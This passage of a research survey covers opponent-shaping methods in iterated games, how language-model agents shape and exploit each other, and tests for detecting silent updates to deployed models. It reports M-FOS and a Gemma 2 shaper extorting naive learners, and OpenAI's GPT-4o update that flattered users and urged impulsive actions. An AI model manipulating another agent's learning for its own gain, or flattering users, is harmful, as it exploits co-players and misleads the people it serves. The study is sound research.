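LOLA's learner model is wrong whenever the co-player also uses LOLA, because each agent assumes the other is a naive learner that will adapt to it. Letcher and colleagues illustrate the problem with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem bicycle. Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose if their efforts don't balance. If the riders apply forces x and y, their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y.

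Two naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with an average loss of 0. A LOLA rider pushes harder, expecting the other to ease off in response. The other rider does the same, so neither eases off. With a step size of 0.1, x + y settles at 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

An obvious remedy is to give each rider a better model of the other. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its co-player uses LOLA, a third-order agent assumes that its co-player is second-order, and so on. Willi and colleagues proved that this series need not converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, if both riders start from zero, the first step is 2 for a naive learner, 6 for a LOLA agent, 14 for a second-order agent, and 30 for a third-order agent.

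Willi and colleagues' method, COLA ("consistent LOLA"), avoids the endless series. It trains two neural networks, one to produce each player's update, until each update is the right shaping response to the other. The players' models of each other's learning are then approximately correct. In the prisoner's dilemma, when the assumed learning rate was high, COLA agents came close to the best total payoff with a noisy version of tit-for-tat, although the networks matched each other less well there than in most of the other games. COLA also converged at some assumed learning rates that made LOLA diverge. But Willi and colleagues proved that even fully consistent agents can move away from the good outcomes in the tandem game, so arrogance isn't only a result of modelling the other player wrongly.

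Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), the method of Letcher and colleagues, limits the shaping instead. It multiplies the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1, small enough that the whole update never points against LookAhead's. The factor also shrinks towards zero near points where naive learners would stop. In the tandem game, SOS agents reached an average loss of 0, and in the prisoner's dilemma they learned tit-for-tat as well as LOLA agents did. Limiting the shaping has a drawback, though, because Hutter found that a LOLA agent exploits an SOS agent in the tandem game.

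Mutual shaping is most dangerous in chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which both players get 0 if they both swerve and −100 if neither does. If only one swerves, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. Pairs of naive learners averaged about 0, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96. After a single update, a LOLA agent usually went straight with high probability. This works against a naive learner, which then learns to swerve, but when two LOLA agents played each other, both kept going straight.

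Whether LOLA agents crash depends partly on how they calculate the payoff after the co-player's learning step. Willi and colleagues found that they crashed when they used the first-order approximation above, but swerved at high assumed learning rates when they calculated the payoff exactly. COLA agents also swerved, while SOS agents crashed. Still, the example shows that modeling a co-player's learning can lead to far worse conflict than not modeling it.

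### When the co-player's workings are hidden

In its exact form, LOLA requires the co-player's payoffs, step size and policy parameters. An agent that sees only moves has to guess the parameters, and many sets of parameters can produce the same moves. In the Coin Game, where players should leave coins of the other's colour alone, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they had full access to each other's networks, and about 60 per cent when they had to infer the networks from play.

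Knowing the co-player's behaviour and step size exactly would not be enough to predict how it learns either. Suppose a co-player cooperates with probability 0.9. It might store that probability directly, or it might store the logarithm of its odds of cooperating (9 to 1). With the same step size, one learning step changes the probability about 120 times as much in the first case as in the second. The two co-players behave identically until they start to learn, and then the first appears to switch abruptly while the second hardly changes.

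*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) showed that two neural networks with the same behaviour but different weights could behave very differently after one LOLA update. With neural-network policies, LOLA often ended in constant defection. The paper's method, POLA, raises each player's payoff while penalising changes in its action probabilities rather than its weights. In the ideal version, agents that behave alike before an update also behave alike after it. The practical version only approximates this, but it learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA, even when agents had to infer each other's policies.

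An agent also needs less inside knowledge if it predicts what a co-player wants instead of how the co-player calculates its next step. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the co-player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total future payoff it can expect after that action. The agent's own policy affects Q. If the agent defects more often after the co-player defects, this lowers the co-player's Q for defection, so the co-player defects less. The agent can calculate this effect without simulating any learning steps. In the Coin Game, LOQA trained in two hours, while POLA took eight on the same hardware.

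*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reduces the idea to a short formula. A player's advantage in a round is how much better the round's actions were for it than it could have expected. Advantage Alignment adds up the agent's past advantages, giving older ones less weight, and multiplies the total by the co-player's current advantage. The agent uses the product to adjust the probability of its current action.

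| | Current round favours the co-player | Current round hurts the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has been doing better than expected | Make the action more likely | Make the action less likely |
| Agent has been doing worse than expected | Make the action less likely | Make the action more likely |

Under this rule, an agent returns good for good and harm for harm, which typically produces something like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's shaping term has almost the same form, and that LOLA's has a similar one under certain conditions. They also proved that the extra term vanishes when both players are already at a Nash equilibrium. Constant mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so the term does not move two players who always defect towards cooperation.

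The rule responds to results and ignores their causes, so a co-player's random experiment that hurts the agent counts as harm just as a deliberate defection would. A few experiments should make little difference, because each update averages over many games, but steady drift from learning wouldn't average out. The method also needs an estimate of the co-player's payoffs. In a bargaining test, Duque and colleagues made both players' values public, because Advantage Alignment uses those values and would otherwise have had an unfair edge over agents that did not.

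The most recent version handles more than two players. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) used Advantage Alignment in a simulated economy where companies can spend money to reduce a shared climate risk and investors move capital between them. Under the default settings, even extreme incentives to invest responsibly hardly changed behaviour, so they made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective to create a social dilemma. Advantage Alignment agents then ended with more total wealth than agents trained with PPO.

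### Learning to exploit a learner

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS ("model-free opponent shaping"), learns by trial and error how to influence a co-player. It treats the co-player's whole learning process as one long game. On each move of this long game, the agent picks a policy for the next episode of the ordinary game, both sides play the episode, and the co-player learns from it. The agent tries to maximise its total payoff over 100 episodes, so it can accept early losses if they teach the co-player behaviour that benefits the agent later. Nobody has to write down the co-player's learning rule, but M-FOS still depends on that rule because it is trained against learners that use it.

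The table gives average payoffs per round in the prisoner's dilemma, again with −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

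LOLA got a higher payoff than the naive learner it shaped, but the learner also did better than it would have with another naive learner. M-FOS pushed the naive learner's payoff below the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating enough, then alternated between defecting and an extortionate policy, under which the learner gained by cooperating but M-FOS gained more. The learner adjusted only a little after each episode, so it was always responding to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped.

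The result against LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better score for each pairing. The version that exploited LOLA was trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many candidates. The version trained with PPO scored −1.03 and LOLA scored −1.02, both close to the score for full cooperation.

The same method can produce fair play with different training partners. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners when trained against them, whereas two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate. Lu and colleagues got this result by first training each agent against naive learners, then gradually replacing those learners with other M-FOS agents.

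#### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested whether language models can shape each other in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025). Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and each move was a single token such as "C" or "D". The naive learner saw only the result of the last round and updated its weights after every game. The shaper also saw a running count of outcomes and updated its weights only after every five games, so it learned from how its behaviour in one game affected the learner in the next.

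After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives the average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner paired with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

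In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper started out cooperative, then sharply cut its cooperation to a level just high enough to keep the learner cooperating. It held that level for a while, then slowly reduced it to almost nothing. The learner ended up with a tenth of what constant defection would have guaranteed it. The exploitation also worked on learners that started out cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past outcomes was not enough to produce the same effect.

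In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. In the last game, mutual cooperation had the highest payoff for the shaper but not for the learner, and every pair with a shaper learned to cooperate. A shaper can thus lead a cautious or selfish learner to cooperate if the shaper's own payoffs reward cooperation.

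Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model in two-action games where the players did not talk to each other. Larger models that can negotiate may be harder to shape, or better at shaping others. On the defensive side, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit.

A naive learner makes the opposite mistake from an agent that takes a co-player's every experiment for betrayal. It treats the shaper as part of its environment, so when the shaper starts acting against it, the learner registers only that the same actions now bring less reward.

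### Does a learner model prevent the misreading?

A correct learner model would prevent many false accusations. Suppose a co-player's cooperation rate drifts down from 95 per cent by 0.1 percentage points per round. After 250 rounds the rate is 70 per cent, and the co-player has defected about 44 times. A model that assumes a fixed rate of 95 per cent predicts 12 or 13 defections, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. The actual number is roughly nine standard deviations higher, which under that model looks like a drastic change in behaviour. A learner model with the right speed of drift predicts 44 defections, which matches what happened.

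But suppose the learner model has the right rule and assumes half the true speed. It then expects about 28 defections, with a standard deviation of 5, and the actual number is three standard deviations too high. The agent could easily conclude that its co-player had stopped learning in the usual way and begun to exploit it. This is the original mistake one level up, with a fixed learning rule in place of a fixed policy. An agent whose owner raises its learning rate halfway through would look just as suspicious, even though a faster learner isn't necessarily a hostile one. (The L-TFT test described earlier has the same weakness when it assumes the wrong learning rate.)

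An observer can also misjudge a learning agent by being wrong about its objective, even if it correctly models how the agent learns. In the prisoner's dilemma with a bonus, an observer that knew only the standard payoffs would expect the shaper to learn to defect, and would have to explain its steady cooperation as a mistake or a trap.

An agent can have the right learning rule for its co-player and still be wrong about how the co-player assigns credit. LOLA assumes that the co-player responds to its long-run payoff, including the retaliation that follows a defection. The small learner instead lowers its estimate for cooperation when a co-player punishes it, as it did against the grim player. An agent that mistook the small learner for the naive learner LOLA assumes would expect punishment to teach it to cooperate, and might punish it harder when that failed.

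A better prediction also doesn't make an agent more forgiving. In the worked example above, the shaping term made the agent less likely to cooperate after a defection, whatever its cause, because that was how it could influence its co-player. Under the resulting tit-for-tat, a single accidental defection can set off a long run of retaliation. Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma had no execution errors, so their results don't show how well pairs of LOLA agents would cope with them.

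Shaping can create behaviour that looks hostile. In Hutter's version of the ultimatum game, a proposer divides $10 either equally or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The responder always accepts an equal split. A naive responder learns to accept the unequal one too, because $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder can learn to refuse it, because a naive proposer shifts towards equal splits once fewer than five eighths of its unequal offers are accepted. A proposer that assumed fixed strategies might mistake these refusals for spite, although the responder is giving up $2 now to get $5 later.

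The experiments in this section measured payoffs and final policies, not how often an agent mistook a co-player's learning for defection, so the argument that learner models reduce such mistakes depends mainly on calculations like the one above. An agent could hedge by considering a list of several learning rules, speeds and objectives, but this has the same limits as a Bayesian's list of strategies. An agent trained against many kinds of partner can form its expectations of co-players from experience, without anyone writing the list.

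## Does training with varied and changing partners make agents more tolerant?

Agents that learn with a single partner often pick up conventions, which are habits that only that partner shares. The two radio users in the second section earn a point when they choose the same channel. If one pair settles on channel 1 and another on channel 2, both pairs score perfectly, but nobody scores if they swap partners. The pricing programs that undercut each other after a change of partner had a similar problem.

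The usual remedy is to train an agent with many partners. This can prepare it for unfamiliar partners, but not necessarily for a partner whose strategy changes.

### Many partners, or one partner that changes

Most training varies the partner between episodes (complete training games). Each partner keeps the same policy for the whole episode, so the agent learns to identify its partner early and then rely on that identification. *ReCollab* (2025) is an extreme example. Its agent briefly watches a teammate at the start of a 400-step episode, predicts which of five types it is, and chooses a matching policy. The agent can't switch policies later, a restriction meant to keep its behaviour stable. If the teammate changed after that choice, the agent would keep giving the wrong response until the episode ended.

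The alternative is to let a partner's policy change during an episode. Only this directly trains an agent to expect that its first judgment of a partner may become outdated. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found in *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change*, using a method called Fastap, that training agents to identify partners quickly can also help indirectly.

Fastap generates many groups of teammates and sorts similar groups into clusters. It then trains a neural network to summarise how the current teammates behave. The training favours summaries that settle quickly, stay steady until the teammates change, and differ clearly between clusters. According to the training procedure, teammates change mid-episode only in tests, although the results section also mentions a rate of change "during training".

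In one test, two trained agents and one or two teammates collected food on a small grid in episodes of 25 steps. Some food required several agents to act together. The table gives the average score, where 1 means all the food was collected. ODITS is an earlier method that also summarises teammates' behaviour, and QMIX is a standard method that doesn't.

| Teammates | Fastap | ODITS | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
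| Fixed | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.569 |
| Replaced every 5 to 8 steps | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.306 |
| Replaced every 3 steps | 0.384 | 0.342 | 0.222 |

With fixed teammates, Fastap and ODITS scored almost the same. When teammates changed every 5 to 8 steps, Fastap's score fell by an eighth and ODITS's by nearly half. Without the clusters, Fastap's score in that test fell to 0.400. When teammates changed every 3 steps, results varied too much between runs to tell which method did better.

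Fastap is now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison shows that a good score with fixed partners is a poor predictor of how well an agent will cope with change. The changes were abrupt replacements, so the test did not cover gradual changes as a partner learns. All the agents also shared one reward, so a teammate could let the others down but had nothing to gain by exploiting them.

Newer work tests teams whose members change during a task. In *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026), robots chase a target with unfamiliar partners that were trained by different algorithms and may join or leave mid-episode. *One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026) trained teams with fixed members to carry objects, then removed one of five carriers while they were moving a table. The other four spread out and finished moving it, because the policy checks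 which teammates are present at every step. This was a single demonstration, and a missing carrier is much easier to detect than a carrier with a new policy.

### Partners unlike those in training

An agent can fail even with partners that never change if they differ from those it trained with. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested this in a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver orders. They used sequence models, which are neural networks that take in a history of play and predict what should come next. Through in-context learning, such a model can use recent play to adapt during the game without any change to its weights.

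The training data came from games with 80 partners, all produced by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed four kinds of hand-written rules, and each kept the same policy throughout. The table shows average scores for three ways of training the model and for an agent that acted at random.

| Kitchen layout | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO-Offline | Random |
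|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The trained models did barely better than random play in familiar kitchens and worse in new ones. They scored most of their points with the most capable kind of partner, which could fill orders almost alone. In one familiar kitchen, two of the models scored −18.0 and −23.4 with the least capable kind, while the random agent scored 0. The models also showed almost no improvement over 100 episodes with the same partner. Longer histories, larger models and information about the partner's actions did not solve the problem.

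Jing and colleagues found that the failure persisted with new partners of the kind used in training, so unfamiliar kinds of partner can't fully explain it. The models seem never to have learned to identify a partner in this game. Training with varied partners gives an agent the chance to learn this skill but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Older results are consistent with this. In *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020), a simple learner trained with every type of teammate still failed to reach the best possible score with each of them. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Few-shot Coordination* that simple independent learners playing the cooperative card game Hanabi mostly adapted to new partners as quickly as a leading method designed to play well with strangers from the first move.

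### Learning to read a co-player during a game

In a simpler game, training with varied partners produced both in-context learning and cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. In each round, both players scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other player scored −1.

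Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed agent. Each fixed agent had the same kind of policy as the agents in the original LOLA experiments, with its five probabilities of cooperating drawn at random. The learner was not told which kind of co-player it faced, so it had to work this out from the co-player's moves.

The learners used a small recurrent network, a sequence model that updates a running summary of the game each round. Weis and colleagues trained it either with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, or with their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which the network learns to predict moves and payoffs. Before each move, a PPI agent simulates the next 15 rounds for each action and raises the probability of the action that does better. They first trained the PPI network on 200,000 games between random fixed agents,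 then retrained it 30 times, adding 20,000 new games each time.

Both kinds of learner came to cooperate with other learners, on average over ten runs. Two further experiments removed parts of the set-up:

- When the experimenters told each learner what it was facing, including the exact probabilities of any fixed agent, the learners ended in mutual defection.
- When they removed the fixed agents, so that each learner trained only against another learner, the result was again mutual defection.

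The second result shows that variety mattered. The first is more surprising, because better information made the outcome worse. Weis and colleagues argue that adapting during the game leads to cooperation, and a learner that knows its co-player's identity has no need to adapt.

### From exploitation to cooperation

Their explanation starts from the fact that an agent that adapts to its co-player within a game can be led into an unfair bargain. Suppose an exploiter cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its co-player cooperates, and never after its co-player defects. A co-player that always cooperates averages 0.2 points per round, while one that always defects gets 0. An agent that looks for the best response will therefore cooperate, and the exploiter will average 1.4. M-FOS used this kind of extortion against naive learners.

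If two such exploiters meet, cooperation dies out, because neither forgives a defection. But each can then gain by cooperating more, because a cooperative move loses the agent 1 point but raises the other's chance of cooperating by 0.6, which is worth 1.2 points. Learning therefore pushes both towards cooperation.

Weis and colleagues tested this path in three steps. First, they trained an agent only against fixed agents, and it learned to find the best response to each during a game. Second, they froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. Third, they paired two extorting agents. Cooperation rose within each game as the agents adapted to each other, and rose further from game to game as their weights changed.

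In the second step, the exploiter earned about 0.9 with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. If these are averages per round, the A2C exploiter's victim earned at most 0.5, and the PPI exploiter earned slightly less than it would have from steady mutual cooperation. The third step was less reliable with A2C, where pairs first moved towards cooperation but some later fell back into defection.

The three steps show that each part of the process can occur. Partly trained agents from the mixed pool also tried to extort each other early in a game and then cooperated more, which suggests that the same process occurred there. Weis and colleagues hope the process will carry over to large language models, which also learn in context, but their evidence comes from small networks in one game with two actions.

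The game also made it unusually easy for the training pool to cover the possible fixed agents. Five probabilities describe each one completely, so 3,125 well-chosen agents would be enough for every possible fixed agent to be within 0.1 of one of them on all five. The first 200,000 games alone could cover this range of agents densely. A partner in a cooking game can't be described with so few numbers, and a company's software agent is even harder to describe.

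The training also did not make agents generally tolerant. They mostly defected against fixed agents that did not reciprocate, which is the best response. If a fixed agent responded only to the learner's last move, and its two probabilities of cooperating were random, it would reward cooperation enough to make it worthwhile in only one case in eight. Learners met changing behaviour only from other learners, which adapted within a game. The experiments measured how much agents cooperated, but did not test how a trained agent would react if a reliable co-player suddenly began to explore or drift.

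### When some agents learn faster than others

A population can also vary in how fast its members learn. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated agents that each had two probabilities: reciprocity, the chance of cooperating after a co-player cooperates, and forgiveness, the chance of cooperating after the co-player defects. The agents were naive learners, and each adjusted both probabilities at its own learning rate to raise its average payoff against the whole population.

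| Who learns together | Learning rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 agents | All 0.2 | Constant defection |
| 2,500 agents | Spread from 0.01 to 0.39 | Generous tit-for-tat |
| A population with random noise in its updates | Equal | Close to generous tit-for-tat |
| 1,000 isolated pairs with random noise | All 0.02 | 98.9% of pairs below 5% cooperation |

Cooperating took 0.5 points from an agent and gave its co-player 1 point. It raised the agent's own score overall only if it made the co-player more likely to cooperate by more than one half, the same threshold as in the extortion example. That increase is the co-player's reciprocity minus its forgiveness. The agents started with random strategies, where this difference averages zero, so at first they all learned to cooperate less.

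With equal learning rates, the strongest reciprocators lost much of their reciprocity in this early decline. With varied rates, the fast learners were close to constant defection before the slow ones had changed much. Among constant defectors, an agent rarely sees a cooperative move to return, so its reciprocity hardly affects its payoff. Learning then lowers forgiveness 999 times as fast as reciprocity. Slow learners that began with high reciprocity therefore stopped forgiving but kept returning cooperation, which made them close to tit-for-tat.

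Once there were enough of these agents, cooperation became advantageous again and the other agents began to cooperate too. Forgiveness then rose to about one half, the level at which a co-player earns the same whatever it does. Wolfe and Plotkin checked the explanation by changing the learning rates just after forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had learned at varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after switching to low, equal rates, because its slow learners had already preserved reciprocity. A population that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection after switching to varied ones.

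Varied rates also helped cooperation survive disturbances. The experimenters moved some agents slightly away from generous tit-for-tat in 500 tests with varied rates and 500 with equal rates. Only the populations with varied rates returned to full reciprocity, and they did so every time.

The result for isolated pairs is the most relevant to two firms that deal only with each other, and it is discouraging. But both members of each pair learned at the same rate, so the result doesn't show what would happen if one learned faster. Even in populations of ten, results were mixed. The study shows how a varied population can learn to forgive, but it doesn't test whether the agents would misread each other, because they knew exactly which change would raise their payoff and never had to infer anyone's policy.

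### Can an agent learn too much tolerance?

An agent learns from its training partners how much it gains by being patient with defection. Suppose a co-player has just begun to defect, ten rounds remain, and the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma in the first section. Some co-players are learners that will defect for two more rounds and then return to cooperation if the agent keeps cooperating. The others are exploiters that will defect until the end. Continuing to cooperate earns the agent 24 points with a learner and none with an exploiter. Retaliating at once leads to mutual defection and earns 10 points with either.

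Patience earns more than immediate retaliation if more than 42 per cent of such co-players are learners. In a training pool where 90 per cent are learners, a patient agent averages 21.6 points. If its owner then deploys it where only 10 per cent are learners, patience averages 2.4 points, whereas immediate retaliation would have earned 10.

A better rule is to cooperate for three rounds, then retaliate if the co-player is still defecting. This earns 24 points with a learner and 7 with an exploiter. An agent has a reason to learn both the initial tolerance and the later retaliation only if its training pool contains both learners and exploiters. Pools in which all agents share a reward, as in the food-collecting and cooking games, contain no exploiters.

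An exploiter that learns can also find out how much defection an agent tolerates and stay just within that limit. In the extortion test of Weis and colleagues, the exploiter trained against a victim whose weights were frozen, as could happen if a company deployed a finished agent among rivals that were still learning. That victim had trained only with fixed agents, so the test doesn't show how well agents from the mixed pool would resist extortion.

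The populations with varied learning rates faced the same danger. As average forgiveness approached one half, several agents began to defect more often. Most of the others responded by forgiving less, and all but one of the agents that had defected more returned to full reciprocity. The agents could adjust because they were still learning. An agent whose forgiveness was fixed above one half would have remained exploitable in that game, even if it had learned to forgive from partners that weren't trying to exploit it.

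## What happens when a deployed AI agent is updated without notice?

Most of the learners discussed so far changed a little after every round or game, while the co-player watched. With commercial AI agents, a developer usually trains a new version out of the co-player's sight, then replaces the old one with it, often under the same name. The co-player sees the result of thousands of small learning steps as a single jump, which looks more like a deliberate switch than learning drift.

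Suppose delivery firm A runs its agent on a language model that it rents from a developer, and the developer replaces the model the night before day 101. The new version is more cautious about lending. Firm B's agent sees a hundred days of lending followed by a refusal, but this is not a deliberate switch against B. Firm A has changed nothing, and the developer chose the update without ever having heard of B.

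### What can change behind one name

An agent's behaviour depends on its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its system prompt (its standing instructions), its tools, what its memory keeps, and the servers that run it. A change to any of these can alter its policy while its name and role stay the same.

An agent can also adapt within a conversation, because each reply depends on the text so far. It still follows one policy that reacts to history, as tit-for-tat does, whereas an update replaces the policy. Starting a new conversation can help tell the two apart, because the effects of an update remain, while adaptation to the old conversation disappears unless the agent's memory carries it over.

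### Cases the companies have described

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a small user trial gave good results, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it.

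By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day. The update, the new prompt and the return to the old version therefore changed the behaviour users saw three times in less than a week. Since the update had made the model more agreeable, a co-player used to easy concessions could have mistaken the return to normal for defection.

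In another case, the change in the model's behaviour was unintended. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that intermittently degraded its Claude models between August and early September 2025. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a figure also reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one request misdirected.

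The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again. A co-player would therefore see a run of odd moves, which looks like a change of policy. If the fault had affected each request independently, the odd moves would have been scattered, much like exploration noise.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes from spring 2026. All three affected the software around the models, not the models themselves.

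| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default amount of reasoning | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| System prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

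The memory bug seems the most dangerous for cooperation. The agent kept acting but progressively lost the record of why it had made its choices. A negotiating agent with the same fault might break an agreement because it no longer had its reasons for making it, though this is an extrapolation from reports about programming. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. The three changes also reached different users at different times, so the company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and a co-player would have had much less information than the company did.

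A provider can also serve an entirely different model under an old name. In January 2026, Together AI, which runs other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model about twice the size. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected the change with their own test, and the company's public changelog helped them confirm it (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

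### Testing whether a model has changed

An outsider usually can't inspect a model's weights but can compare its answers before and after a suspected change. In a well-known early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared how different versions of ChatGPT behaved. The study is now mainly of historical interest, partly because they already knew the versions differed. Newer methods test whether a model has changed at all.

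*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference version and to the service under test, then compares the responses token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). If both samples come from the same model, responses should resemble each other as much across samples as within them. The tester can estimate how large a difference chance could produce by shuffling the responses between the samples many times and recalculating the difference each time.

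A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and these probabilities contain more information than the words it produces. Some services report the highest ones. To detect changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token and record the logarithms of the reported probabilities. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages over several requests. Only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported probabilities.

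The 2026 method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. With randomness set to the minimum, the model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie. The method takes 50 reference samples for each of five such prompts and later compares them with three new samples per prompt. If the tokens are equally likely, three samples agree by chance a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would give many false alarms, but all five would give one together in only about one test in a thousand.

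Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which can look like a change of model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring how unlikely each response is under the model the provider claims to use. It adjusts for the level of randomness that best fits the whole batch, then counts the responses that remain very unlikely. The tester has to run a copy of the claimed model, so the method works only when that model's weights are available.

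The table compares the four methods. The AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Data for one test | Result in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 responses from each version | Median power of 77%, with a 5% false-alarm rate |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 one-token replies from each version | AUC 0.92 |
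| Tied tokens | 15 new one-token replies, compared with 250 stored ones | AUC 0.90 |
| API-TAIL | 200 responses | Power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms at or below 7% for every ordinary honest service |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies tested different kinds of change. API-TAIL, for instance, had to detect a substitute model that answered only a tenth of the requests. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same range of honest settings, its power in their short-response tests fell to zero.

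All these tests also have particular trouble telling closely related models apart, such as successive releases of one model. Gao and colleagues' test distinguished most pairs of different models every time, but it distinguished Llama 3 from Llama 3.1 of the same size only 76 per cent of the time. In one of Mei and colleagues' settings, the previous release supplied up to a quarter of the responses, and API-TAIL detected it at most 7 per cent of the time. That study did not test a full update, in which a different release supplies every response.

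Changes to deployed models seem common. Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models in summer 2024 differed from the published weights. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 services over more than four months of hourly checks, or 0.86 per service per year of observation. The tied-token method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 services in 23 days. The actual false-alarm rates in the two monitoring studies are unknown, because providers rarely say what they changed. Of the four providers the log-probability researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

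### Why a detected change may not affect cooperation

The most sensitive tests can detect a single step of further training, which may have no effect on how an agent plays a repeated game. One of the 37 suspected changes probably affected only how the service turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance their test measures and differences in accuracy on a programming task.

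The test can also miss an important change. Anthropic's 2026 changes affected Claude Code but not the company's programming interface, so someone testing the models through that interface would have found nothing wrong.

A more relevant approach is to test the behaviour itself. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that lets the tester choose a behaviour and decide how large a shift to tolerate. In its examples, toxic language and translation quality, the test detected changes using hundreds of prompts. A co-player could adapt the idea by presenting the agent with hundreds of positions from their game, but only if it can question the agent outside the game. Otherwise it has to wait for enough real moves, which delays detection.

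A general test for model changes still helps to interpret a defection. Suppose that an agent's model changes 0.86 times a year, that one change in twenty leads it to defect, and that each week the agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of deliberately switching to defection without a model change. If the agent starts to defect, the chance that an update caused it is about 14 per cent. If a perfectly reliable test shows that the model changed that week, the chance rises to about 91 per cent.

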